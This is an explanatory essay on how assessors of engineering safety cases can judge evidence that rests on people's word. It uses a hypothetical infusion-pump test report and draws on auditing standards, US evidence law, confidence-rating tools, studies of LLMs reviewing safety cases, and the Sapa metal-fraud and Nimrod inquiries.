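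*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) puts SACM records inside Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. In its example, a participant record names Anne Other, "a proof engineer with expertise in the use of Isabelle", who led the verification activity. A technique record links to the proof method she used. Her word matters less than the test engineer's because anyone with Isabelle can run the proof again. But Isabelle can't check that she has the expertise, or that the theorem describes the product customers will get.

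*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) uses "provenance" differently, to mean whether a person or a language model wrote an assurance case. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained neural networks to tell the two apart, and the networks did this well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.94. Their data contained 46 cases by people and 217 by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This kind of provenance covers who wrote the argument, not who ran the tests. It could still matter for the last link in the pump's chain, because if a language model wrote the citation of Test report 17, an assessor should find out whether any engineer has read the report.

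### What a digital signature proves

Several of these records become harder to tamper with if people sign them digitally. To sign a file, a person's software computes a hash of it, the short fingerprint described earlier, and combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. If the check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it.

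To conclude that the quality manager signed, and not just someone with the key, a reader must also assume that the key belongs to the manager and that nobody else used it. The first assumption normally rests on a certificate, which is an attestation by whoever issued it. As for the second, if the manager shares a password with a deputy before going on holiday, the signature will look the same whichever of them signs. The date may also come from the signer's own computer, unless an independent timestamping service supplies it.

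None of this makes the report true, because a signature on a report of tests that nobody ran is just as valid as one on an honest report. Of the four ways a reporting link can fail, a signature does nothing about honest errors, omissions or work not done, and it prevents fabrication only where that means changing a file after someone has signed it. A signature does make the statement harder for the signer to deny later, which may make some people more careful.

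The quality manager's signature on 14 May protects the report only from then on, and the test lead already had the log on the 13th. If the test bench signs each run as it finishes, there is much less time to alter anything. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, removing a run from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the last few runs doesn't break it, so an assessor would still want a run count from another source. The bench would also sign runs recorded with a faulty sensor.

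### Whether annotation is worth the cost

There is little evidence that any of these designs helps reviewers. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and smaller safety arguments from their "preliminary experience", but give no measurements. The Isabelle work offers a worked example, and *ACCESS* demonstrates how a tool could record and check outside files. These show that people can write such annotations, but nobody seems to have measured whether assessors who have them catch more false or incomplete reports than assessors who don't. An experiment with planted errors would be a fairly simple way to test this.

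The added size is easier to estimate. Hawkins and colleagues' template for a single solution has eleven boxes before the author adds any gaps or evidence. Using it for all 42 evidence items in Hobbs and colleagues' train control case would add 462 boxes to the existing 105, making the case more than five times as large. Hawkins and colleagues accept that covering everything may be impractical in a large case, and suggest starting with the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk.

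SACM records don't enlarge the diagram, but somebody still has to create and maintain them. The pump annotation has 32 records, or 43 with the "stated by" relationships. At 43 per item, 42 items would need about 1,800, though many would share people, tools and techniques. Software can fill in the versions, dates and run counts, and those entries are better evidence when they come straight from the source. The entries that people have to type take the most work and most need checking.

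A thorough annotation might do harm if reviewers mistake it for a check. A record with names, times and a valid signature looks much more convincing than a bare "Test report 17", but the person whose word is in doubt could have supplied all of it.

Present evidence therefore doesn't seem to justify annotating every item in full. A much smaller record probably gives most of the benefit for items where an error would leave no trace and the reporter gains from a pass. It would state who did the work, which version they worked on, how many runs they started and who supplied this information. For Test report 17, this fits in a single context symbol. If the run count comes from the log server instead of the test lead, an assessor can see at once that twelve runs are missing.

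## Rules for accepting records in safety standards, auditing and law

An assessor who knows that the test lead counted the runs must still decide whether the count may be relied on. Safety standards, financial auditing and the law of evidence all have rules for such decisions. Auditors and judges have had more practice at making them than safety engineers, often with witnesses who stood to lose money or go to prison.

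### Counter-evidence in the UK defence standard

Defence Standard 00-56 sets safety requirements for companies that supply the UK armed forces. Its fourth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required contractors to provide compelling evidence that was objective where possible and diverse enough that an error in one item would not undermine the whole argument. Contractors could largely choose which evidence to offer. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduces a separate Standard of Best Practice to guide contractors on software.

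A contractor with that much freedom can choose the evidence that looks best. The 2007 edition partly addressed this, but only once people were already using the system. If data from that use seemed to refute the safety case, the contractor had to investigate and fix any confirmed problem.

The current edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), applies the idea earlier. Contractors must carry out engineering activities that can detect counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. They must also identify the most effective methods for showing that each requirement is met, or for producing counter-evidence, and include these methods in their safety management plan.

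"Capable of detecting" is a demanding requirement, which the pump's test script would fail if it read maxDose from the same file as the pump, because it could never detect a wrong limit. The twelve stopped runs are also possible counter-evidence, and the test lead set them aside without much investigation. But the people looking for counter-evidence work for the contractor. Safety case reports have to direct readers to counter-evidence "where it has been identified", so a contractor who didn't look hard may have nothing to disclose.

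Contractors must also demonstrate that their evidence is trustworthy. Other clauses in the 2023 edition suggest some questions to ask about that:

- **Could someone else repeat the work?** Contractors must keep enough information for others to review and repeat all safety-relevant design and analysis.
- **Is the evidence about the thing delivered?** They must record the exact configuration of each item they supply, which would help an assessor notice that the tests were on build 41.
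- **Who did the work, and were they competent?** They must keep evidence of competence for individuals, teams and organisations.

These questions are better at finding honest errors than omissions. A contractor could answer all three well and still leave out the twelve runs.

The standard also requires safety audits by someone independent of the areas being audited, though that person can work for the same contractor. These audits check whether the contractor followed its own plan. The ministry can choose to appoint an outside auditor with a wider role, which includes judging whether the plan itself was good enough.

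Access for outside auditors seems to have narrowed. In 2007, an auditor employed by the ministry was entitled to enter any premises and see any records that the ministry considered necessary, including those of subcontractors. The corresponding clause in 2023 grants "reasonable access to the information set", the contractor's collection of safety data. This allows an auditor to read logs but not to watch a test. Contractors can also cover a subcontractor by assessing the results of its internal audit, which adds a step to the chain of reporting.

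The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, has a useful rule for vague attestations. Its *Judging safety related compliance claims* says that a claim that a product complies with a standard must state which functions it covers. If the claim isn't limited to particular parts or clauses of the standard, readers should assume that it covers all of them, and verify this where necessary. A supplier who wants to promise less has to write down the limits. The same rule would help with the quality manager's ambiguous signature.

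### Kelly's step-by-step review

Tim Kelly, one of the main developers of GSN, set out a way to review arguments in *Reviewing Assurance Arguments* (2007). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes the process, which has four steps:

1. Understand the argument by finding its claims, its evidence and the connections between them.
2. Check that it is well formed, with no circular reasoning or unsupported claims.
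3. Check that the author has written down enough for a reader to follow each step.
4. Criticise it, by asking whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion and looking for anything that would defeat it.

This order saves effort because reviewers don't criticize an argument before they can follow it. But a claim supported by "Test report 17" passes the second step, because a claim with a solution beneath it is well formed. The last two steps should expose hidden testimony if the reviewer asks what connects the report to the claim and what would break that connection.

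An example elsewhere in the GSN standard shows how easy it is to miss testimony. The working group uses one fault tree analysis to support two claims. The analysis's conclusions support the hazard's failure rate, and its introduction supports the claim that the hazard analysis followed a company standard. The evidence for the second claim is therefore, presumably, the analysts' own statement that they followed the standard. The diagram uses the same symbol, a circle, for this evidence and for the calculated failure rate. The working group notes that reviewing the argument might reveal the need for a claim about the analysts' competence. But a competent analyst can still skip a step, so the reviewer would also want the working papers or an outside audit.

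### What auditors do with management's word

Financial auditors face much the same problem as assessors. A company's managers prepare its accounts, hold nearly all the records and benefit if the auditor approves.

International Standard on Auditing 500, *Audit Evidence* (2009), roughly ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence the auditor obtains directly, such as by watching staff apply a control, is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, such as by asking whether they apply it. Outside sources are generally better than the company's own records, documents are better than spoken statements, and originals are better than copies. There are exceptions, since an outside source may be badly informed. Test report 17 would rank fairly low because, although it is a document, the developer produced it and the assessor has it second-hand.

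Auditors give a company's internal records more weight when the company has effective controls, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also record it. The assumption is that one person's work will expose another's mistake or lie. This fails when people collude or when a senior manager overrides the controls, and auditors have to treat management override as a risk in every audit. For the pump, the quality manager's signature is supposed to be such a control. It is a weak one if the manager never opens the log, or if the manager and the test lead both report to someone who has promised a shipping date.

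When auditors use information that the company produced, they have to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. Completeness needs its own test. In a stock count, for example, an auditor can pick items from the company's list and look for them on the warehouse shelves, which exposes listed stock that doesn't exist. To find stock missing from the list, the auditor has to pick items from the shelves and check whether they are on the list.

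The same applies to the pump. Tracing results from Test report 17 back to the logs may expose invented ones, but to find the twelve runs missing from the report, the assessor has to start from the log server. Picking 30 of its 412 logs at random gives about a 60% chance of including at least one of the twelve, and picking 100 gives about 97%. Counting the files would be quicker, if the server has all of them.

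International Standard on Auditing 580, *Written Representations* (2009), also requires auditors to get written statements from management. Managers must confirm that they have fulfilled their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all relevant information and access, and recorded every transaction. These statements are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover. Even a reliable statement doesn't reduce the other work the auditor must do.

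Auditors require managers to sign these core statements, even though the statements prove little, partly because a manager who has to sign may reconsider whether everything really is in the accounts. The auditor also learns something from a refusal. If managers won't give the statements, or the auditor seriously doubts the managers' integrity, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts.

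The auditor should ask people with suitable responsibility and knowledge. Managers may ask their staff before signing and may add "to the best of our knowledge and belief", so they can be responsible for a statement without knowing firsthand that it is true. Similarly, device makers who use the FDA's common premarket notification route sign a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, all the data they submitted are truthful and accurate and no material fact has been omitted. Whoever signs for the pump could do so honestly without having heard of the twelve runs.

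An assessor could apply the audit rule by asking the test lead, as well as a senior manager, to sign a statement that the report accounts for every run that started. The assessor would still check the log.

### Hearsay and business records

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Test report 17 would be hearsay if offered to prove that 400 tests produced no dose above maxDose.

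A court might still admit a hearsay record under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event it describes. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must establish these conditions through testimony or a written certification. The opposing party can keep the record out by showing that its source or the circumstances of its preparation make it untrustworthy.

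The committee that drafted the rules reasoned that such records can be trusted because businesses check them systematically and rely on them, regular record-keeping produces habits of precision, and the people who keep the records have a duty to be accurate. For example, a warehouse that relies on incorrect stock records will soon disappoint a customer.

These reasons apply more strongly to some routine records than to others. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that a train driver had given two days after a collision at a crossing. The driver had since died. The railway took such statements regularly, but the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this one because their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

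If engineers use a raw log every day to find faults, they will probably notice when it is wrong. But a test report in a safety case may exist only to persuade a regulator, in which case nobody inside the company suffers if it leaves something out. An assessor can therefore ask what else the company uses a record for. Routine can also make records less reliable, because someone who has signed the same form two hundred times may sign it without checking.

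When one hearsay statement contains another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each of them, so even if a final report qualifies, any earlier statement it repeats must qualify too. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records too bulky to examine in court, but the party offering it must make the underlying records available to the other side. Under a similar rule, the test lead could summarise 412 logs only if the assessor could see all 412.

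Rule 901 separately requires authentication, which means that whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they say it is. For a physical sample or a disk, this often means a chain of custody, a record of who had the item, when, and what they did with it. The threshold is low, and a gap in the chain often only reduces the weight of the evidence. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify a digital copy by matching its hash to the original's, without a witness having to appear. Neither a chain of custody nor a matching hash shows that the original's contents were true, and a digital signature doesn't either.

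Courts have also had to decide whose statement a machine-produced record is. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that raw data from a laboratory's machines were not statements by the technicians who ran them, so the accused had no right to cross-examine the technicians about the data. The court treated doubts about the machines as a matter of authentication, to be addressed, for instance, with evidence that the process gives accurate results. This is reasonable if someone examines the process, which for the pump log includes the sensor and the settings file.

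### Five ways of checking, and what they cost

The three fields share a handful of methods. The table compares how well each deals with the four ways a reporting link can fail.

| Method | Honest error | Omission | Work not done | Fabrication | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessing the work | Some, if the witness checks the set-up | Yes, for the runs watched | Yes | Mostly | A qualified person has to be there at the time |
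| Sampling raw data | Copying and counting errors, but rarely a faulty set-up | Only if the sample comes from a complete log | Often, because there are no data | Careless cases | Access to the logs, and hours of reading |
| Re-performance | Yes, with an independent set-up | Rarely | Not directly | Often, if the results differ | Equipment, skill and time |
| Separate questioning | Only where people's accounts differ | Often | Often | Sometimes | A few hours, and some goodwill |
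| Penalties for false statements | No | Discourage deliberate cases | Discourage knowing false sign-offs | Discourage it | Investigation and proof, and possibly less openness about mistakes |

If each pump test takes three minutes, watching all 400 takes 20 hours. The assessor could watch a random selection instead, but people may work more carefully when someone is watching. Auditors have the same worry about observation. It also provides evidence only about the time when the auditor was watching.

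Re-performance can confirm a claim without revealing that the original record was false. Suppose the test lead signed for repeat tests on build 42 that nobody ran. If the assessor runs those tests successfully, the assessor has good evidence about the pump but doesn't learn that the signed record is false. The false record may not matter for this claim, but it matters a great deal for the other reports the test lead signed.

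Separate questioning is probably the most useful rule for the effort when the concern is omission. Under Rule 615, either side in a US trial can have witnesses kept out of the courtroom so that they don't hear one another's testimony. An assessor can do this informally by asking the engineer and the test lead separately how many runs stopped early and why. If the engineer remembers a pump fault and the test lead remembers a bench fault, the assessor knows which logs to check.

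Penalties add almost no work per document for the assessor, which makes them attractive for large safety cases. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. But a prosecutor has to prove that the person knew, which is harder when the signer avoided finding out and signed "to the best of my knowledge". Severe penalties could also make people slower to admit honest mistakes, which would do more harm than good if such mistakes are much more common than fraud.

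### Powers that most assessors lack

A court can order a witness to attend, put them under oath and let the other side cross-examine them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drink-driving case, prosecutors offered a laboratory's blood-alcohol report, but the analyst who had signed it was on unpaid leave. They called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither done nor watched the test. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the accused had a right to question the analyst who had certified the result. In most safety reviews, the assessor can question only someone in the colleague's position, often a quality manager.

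*Bullcoming* applies to criminal prosecutions, and it would be unreasonable to demand that the original tester answer questions about every item in a safety case. But most assessors can't insist on questioning even one tester. If they ask to speak to an engineer, the developer can say that the engineer is busy or has left. A customer can secure some of this power by writing access to people, premises and raw logs into the contract before work starts, as the ministry did in 2007. Financial auditors can't compel witnesses either, but they can decline to give an opinion, which seriously threatens a company whose lenders expect one. An assessor's refusal has similar force only if the developer needs the approval.

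Under the business-records exception, courts can safely presume that a routine record is sound because the opposing party has a motive to attack it and legal means of obtaining the documents behind it. Most assessors have no such means. The conditions in Rule 803(6) are still worth copying, but the developer should probably have to show that nothing about a record's preparation is suspicious.

An assessor who can't question the engineer may be able to repeat the test, because the pump and the test bench usually still exist. Courts don't have this advantage, since nobody can repeat a collision at a railway crossing to check the driver's account.

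## Interviews, surveys and trials with safety assessors

People who assess safety cases mostly decide for themselves how to judge the evidence, whereas auditors and judges have to follow detailed rules about records. Researchers have studied how safety assessors judge evidence mainly by asking them. The samples are small, and many participants write safety cases rather than assess them.

### An opinion first, and reasons when asked

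Nair and colleagues drew their list of factors that affect an assessor's confidence from semi-structured interviews with safety experts, in which the interviewer has set topics but can follow up on the answers. The interviews covered how experts judge whether evidence is complete, whether it is sufficient, and how much confidence it deserves overall. Experienced experts often started with a general opinion. When the interviewers questioned them further, the experts traced that opinion to the people who produced the evidence, the process, techniques and tools those people used, and features of the evidence itself. The experts worked in very different ways, and they normally left most of these reasons implicit.

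Experts seem to consider who is behind an evidence item. An assessor who accepts Test report 17 because they have known the test lead for years is weighing testimony, perhaps sensibly. But if the review record contains only the word "adequate", later readers can't tell that the judgement depended on the test lead, and won't know to reopen it if the test lead turns out to be careless. Two assessors might also agree on "adequate" for different reasons.

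One remedy is to store such information with the evidence. In *Safety Evidence Traceability*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues separate the history of a document (who created it, and when) from the history of its use as evidence (who approved it for that purpose). They also want developers to record when one item of evidence weakens another. In their example, a developer cites a review to show that the requirements are accurate, but information about the reviewer's competence gives a reason to doubt it.

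Even with more interviews, researchers couldn't be sure why experts rated a report as they did, because the reasons people give for an opinion may not be what produced it. An expert who liked a report because it was tidy might cite the testers' experience instead. To test whether a detail such as the testers' experience affects the ratings, researchers would have to change only that detail and see whether the ratings changed.

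A larger survey of how engineers manage safety evidence had 52 respondents from 15 countries and 11 application domains. They often assessed evidence with checklists and expert judgement, and mostly checked by hand whether it was complete. That probably means they checked that every required document was there, which would not reveal twelve runs missing from one of those documents. They also organised evidence in text more often than in diagrams, so better diagram notations would not help many of them.

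Nair and colleagues cite this survey in one place to say that expert judgement is the most common method, and in another to say that assessors rely mainly on checklists. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone still has to judge the answers to a checklist's questions.

In a separate online survey, 124 practitioners generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory. Project memory is testimony too, and often nobody has written it down.

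### How EviCA turns reasons into a rating

Nair and colleagues built a prototype tool, EviCA (Evidence Confidence Assessor), to make these implicit reasons explicit. The user draws a GSN diagram, opens an assurance claim point on the arrow between a goal and its solution, and answers questions about the evidence. EviCA then generates a confidence argument with a rating for each part.

Like Hawkins and colleagues' template, the argument covers appropriateness and trustworthiness. EviCA rates appropriateness for both the type of evidence and the particular item, and divides trustworthiness into five built-in factors. The pump questions in the last column are examples.

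| Factor | What the assessor rates | A question about Test report 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Competence, independence, experience in the field, and knowledge of similar evidence | Is the quality manager independent of the test lead? |
| Process and techniques | Past use, clear definition and peer review | Did anyone else review the results? |
| Tools | Qualification under the safety standard, and use within the limits of that qualification | Did the engineer configure the test script properly? |
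| Content | Scope and structure of the document | Does the report have all the required sections? |
| Past use | Earlier use of the same evidence in a similar setting | Has the developer relied on this report before? |

After drafting the factors from the interviews, Nair and colleagues compared them with 16 checklists from aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. They found three factors they had missed, none of which is about whether the work took place: use of a tool within its limits, the scope of the document and its expected structure.

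Almost nothing in the pattern addresses that question. The closest factor is "clear definition", which Nair and colleagues explain as confidence that a process is clearly defined and that people followed it. But the corresponding box in their diagram covers only the definition and leaves out whether people followed it, which is the part that depends on somebody's word. Users can add their own factors, so an assessor who is already worried about missing runs can add one for those.

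EviCA's most useful feature for testimony is probably how it handles ignorance. For each question, the assessor picks one of five grades, from "definitely not" to "absolutely", and states their confidence in it. "Yes, 80%" puts 80% of the assessor's belief on "yes" and leaves the other 20% unassigned. An assessor who has never heard of the testers can leave everything unassigned. On an ordinary form they might tick "maybe", the same answer they might give if they had met the testers and thought them mediocre.

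The tool combines the answers with a technique called evidential reasoning, which carries both the grades and the unassigned belief up the tree. In a worked example about a hazard log, the assessor answers two questions about independence and two about competence:

- The person who verified the log is different from the person who developed it: yes, 80% confident.
- The developer has identified the manager to whom the team reports: absolutely, 100%.
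- There are records of who attended the hazard workshops: maybe, 50%.
- There is information on the competence of the personnel: yes, 80%.

Combined with equal weights, these give 9.9% belief in medium trustworthiness, 45.2% in high and 28.1% in very high, with 16.8% unassigned. The arithmetic is correct, but Nair and colleagues conclude from it that the assessor has medium confidence in the log and very low confidence in their own assessment, which seems to understate both. They apparently sorted the five percentages by size and used the grade of the middle one (9.9%). The median of the distribution itself is "high", however the unassigned belief is allocated. And an assessor who leaves only 16.8% unassigned is 83.2% sure, which is "very high" on the paper's own scale.

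The weights cause a more serious problem, because they are equal unless the user changes them. Suppose an assessor of Test report 17 gives top marks, with full confidence, to all five built-in factors, and adds a sixth for whether the report includes every run. If the assessor knows nothing about the sixth factor, the formula gives 90% belief in very high trustworthiness and leaves 10% unassigned. If the assessor knows for certain that the test lead hid failed runs, and gives the sixth factor the lowest grade, the formula still gives 88% belief in very high trustworthiness.

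Raising the weight of the sixth factor would help, but the assessor would have to realise in advance that one bad answer can make the others irrelevant. Hidden failures undermine the report, but the formula treats them as one poor mark among several good ones. Graydon and Holloway found the same sort of fault in other schemes for calculating confidence.

### Nine answers to a questionnaire

To evaluate EviCA, Nair and colleagues emailed a short presentation and a demonstration video to practitioners and safety experts they knew, asked them to tell others in the field, and posted the material on LinkedIn. Nine people filled in a questionnaire, all with more than two years' experience of safety certification, assurance or assessment.

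Eight of the nine participants agreed that being able to express ignorance or doubt was useful, two of them strongly. Six thought the range of factors was adequate and one disagreed. All nine found the results easy to interpret, despite the labels in the worked example. Seven would use the tool if their organisation had it. Two-thirds agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but the published percentages for that question (67, 33 and 11) add up to 111, so at least one is wrong.

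These answers show that some experienced people liked the idea. The questionnaire followed the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether people expect a tool to be useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it. The evaluation didn't compare assessments made with and without EviCA, so it can't show that the tool helps anyone judge evidence better. The respondents were also volunteers, some of whom knew the people who had built the tool, and anyone who disliked the video could ignore the email.

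### What practitioners rely on

In 2024, researchers published interviews with 19 practitioners who had contributed to real assurance cases. They asked how the practitioners become confident in a case, and coded the transcripts by theme. The most common methods were peer review, looking for arguments that could defeat a claim (often called defeaters), and comparing the case with a checklist.

Of these methods, looking for defeaters seems the most likely to expose hidden testimony. "The engineer may have tested the wrong build" is a defeater, and once it is written down, someone has to answer it. Peer review depends on which documents the reviewer opens. A colleague who reads the argument but never asks for the log will find errors in the reasoning but miss the twelve runs. A checklist depends on its questions, and EviCA reports that its own included little about whether people had left anything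 out.

The practitioners preferred qualitative methods and were wary of quantified ones. They worried that the inputs are subjective, that the resulting number has no clear meaning, and that nobody has established whether the methods can be trusted. Extra work and poor guidance also put them off confidence methods more generally. The example above supports their worry about meaning, since the method's designers appear to have misread its output. But these objections concern particular tools as well as numbers, and an assessor who holds all of them can still count the files on a log server.

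An interviewee's job can affect what they notice about the evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine people who had between six and 25 years' experience in cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. Two were developers, two were safety analysts, three were researchers and only two worked in certification. Developers know how a test report came about and may not notice how much of that a reader has to take on trust. An outside assessor doesn't have that knowledge and is more likely to notice what is missing from the report.

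Research on nuclear regulators describes assessors' own experience more directly. *Safety Demonstration* (2018), a presentation from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and the university NTNU, draws on workshops, case studies and interviews with regulators and their support organisations in six countries. The work was part of the OECD's Halden Reactor Project and concerned digital control systems. The assessors had a large number of documents and too few resources for a complete assessment. Nuclear regulators had no common approach, so assessors had to work out which evidence was acceptable, how to weigh different kinds of evidence and when to stop.

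The amount of reading is a problem in other industries too. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. If it took half a day to trace each document back to the people who did the work, one assessor would need nearly 200 working days, or most of a year. The interviews give little information about how assessors choose the few documents they do trace.

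Yu and colleagues also repeat two of Tim Kelly's warnings about reviews. Reviewers may have to work so hard to find the argument in a large safety case that they end up commenting on its presentation. Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know as much about the system as they do. This assumption could easily hide testimony. For example, a safety engineer who knows that the test lead always leaves out bench faults may not think to mention it.

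### The missing experiments

No published controlled experiment seems to have measured how many assessors notice when evidence in a safety case has been deliberately removed, weakened or falsified. Nair and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there had been little research on expert judgement in safety assessment, considering how much assessors rely on it. The later interviews cover what practitioners do and prefer, but don't measure how often they are right.

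In one such experiment, researchers could give half the assessors Test report 17 alone and the other half the report with a run count from the log server, then count how many in each group ask about the twelve missing runs. Finding enough assessors would be hard. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second would notice, the researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is more than four times as many people as in the 2024 interviews. Planting several errors in each case would reduce the number of assessors needed.

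People who know they are in an experiment may also check evidence more carefully than they would at work. The researchers would therefore need to include some sound cases, to test whether a group that catches more errors is just more suspicious of everything. An assessor who queries every report will catch the false one, but no company could answer all the queries.

Watching real reviews would avoid some of this artificiality. Researchers did this at the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, in an ethnographic study of how assessors judge companies' claims about a drug's benefits and risks. An observer can see which documents an assessor opens, whereas an assessor interviewed later may misremember. But the observer usually doesn't know which documents are false, so observation can't measure how often assessors detect them either.

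### Language models as reviewers

Software can read 500 pages without tiring, so it might take over part of the work. Yu and colleagues tested whether large language models can review safety cases written in GSN. They turned established review criteria into formal rules covering each criterion, the problems a reviewer might find under it and possible fixes. They used these rules to write prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The safety cases came from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

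Most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to help the developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. AI models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably do better at the same task.

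The choice of task limits the result more than the age of the models does. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review could score well on all three and still accept a report of tests that nobody ran. A model given only the text of the pump's safety case could flag that nothing in it supports the number 400, or generate a question about how the testers confirmed the build. It might produce such questions more consistently than a tired person would, but it could not answer them, because the twelve runs appear on the log server and not in the case.

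Better models won't remove that limit unless someone also gives them access to the records. With access to the log server, a model could read all 412 logs, where a human assessor might have time for 30, but it would still have only what the files record. The assessor would also have to rely on the model's account of the logs, which adds a reporting link. The assessor can check this link more easily than most by comparing the account with a few of the logs.

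## Accidents and inquiries in which the records were wrong

Nobody has measured how often assessors miss false records, but after an accident or a tip-off, investigators sometimes trace a document back to the people who did the work. They have time and legal powers that most assessors lack, so their findings show what happened at the start of the testimony chain.

### Altered tests of rocket parts

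On 24 February 2009, NASA launched the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO), a climate satellite, on a Taurus XL rocket. The fairing, a clamshell cover that protects the satellite during launch, failed to separate, and OCO never reached orbit. New Atlas reports that a similar failure destroyed another climate satellite, Glory, in March 2011. The early investigations found no technical root cause. In 2019, NASA announced that its investigators had identified the cause as faulty aluminium from the manufacturer Sapa Profiles. The Los Angeles Times (2019) put the losses at more than $700 million.

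Sapa made extrusions, long pieces of metal with a fixed cross-section. Its laboratories checked their quality with tensile tests, in which a machine slowly stretches a sample until it tears and measures the force at each stage. Sapa admitted that it altered test results and gave customers false certificates, according to court documents covered in Occupational Health & Safety's *Faulty Materials Caused Two Launch Failures* (2019). Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that one of those customers was Orbital Sciences, which built the Taurus XL. Aerospace Testing International reports that the metal went into the rail of the fairing.

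| Link | What the next person received | Who could tell that something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sapa's laboratory tests a sample | The machine's measurements | Anyone who compared them with the customer's requirement |
| Someone at Sapa alters the result | A figure that the machine did not produce | Whoever changed it, and anyone who had seen the original |
| Sapa sends Orbital a certificate | A formal statement based on the altered figure | The same people at Sapa |
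| Orbital builds the metal into a fairing | A finished rocket | Anyone who tested the metal again |
| NASA decides to launch | | Nobody, without new tests or Sapa's original data |

NASA's decision to launch depended on a figure from Sapa's laboratory, even if no one who approved the launch had seen the certificate. A safety case for the rocket could have been wrong even with a sound argument about the fairing and a genuine certificate from the right supplier.

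If a customer had asked Sapa whether the metal had passed, Sapa would only have produced the certificate again. The customer needed to ask for the machine's original output or, better, a spare piece from the same batch. Orbital had the metal, so it was well placed to send a piece to another laboratory. Repeating the test this way is fairly cheap, and it works even when everyone at the supplier is lying, as long as the supplier doesn't choose the piece.

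Customers may have had little reason to check. Sapa falsified thousands of certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who had bought from it for a decade without trouble might well have thought it had the sort of record Hume asked for, but they knew only that nobody had contradicted its reports. Many parts are stronger than they need to be, so substandard metal can perform adequately for years without prompting anyone to look at the paperwork.

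Provenance annotation would probably not have stopped the fraud. A record of the laboratory, the machine, the technician and the date could have been true, because the tests took place. The annotation would have helped only if it had linked to a copy of the machine's output that Sapa's staff couldn't edit. It would have been much more useful once the fraud was known, when hundreds of customers had to work out which of their products contained Sapa's metal.

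Sapa admitted to the altered results and the false certificates. NASA itself found the connection to the two lost satellites, after a multiyear investigation.

### The Nimrod's unfinished safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent review, later said the cause was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called it a purely technical failure. But BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

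BAE had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In the passages quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's findings about BAE. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The most important hazard, H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct, was in both groups, so they overlap and together make up less than 70% of the hazards. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave considered at least part of BAE's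 conduct deliberate.

The chain therefore started with BAE's analysts, who were in a position to know that they had not finished H73. It went through BAE's representatives at the meetings to the project team and its adviser, and ended with a wing commander's signature. The wing commander had not checked the work carefully, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

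In this case the people being misled were the project team and QinetiQ, who were in the same room as the people who knew. They could have asked in ten seconds how many hazards were still open and whether any of them could destroy the aircraft. They may not even have needed an honest answer. "Open" and "Unclassified" were BAE's own labels, so presumably anyone with the full list of hazards could have counted them, whereas Sapa's customers had no such list.

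QinetiQ's role was to make the chain safer, but an adviser who relies on the author's presentation does not independently check the evidence. The sign-off looks the same whether or not the adviser has made that check, so the project team could easily have missed the difference. Haddon-Cave held QinetiQ partly responsible for the failure of the safety case. An adviser, like the pump's quality manager, needs to be asked what they looked at before signing.

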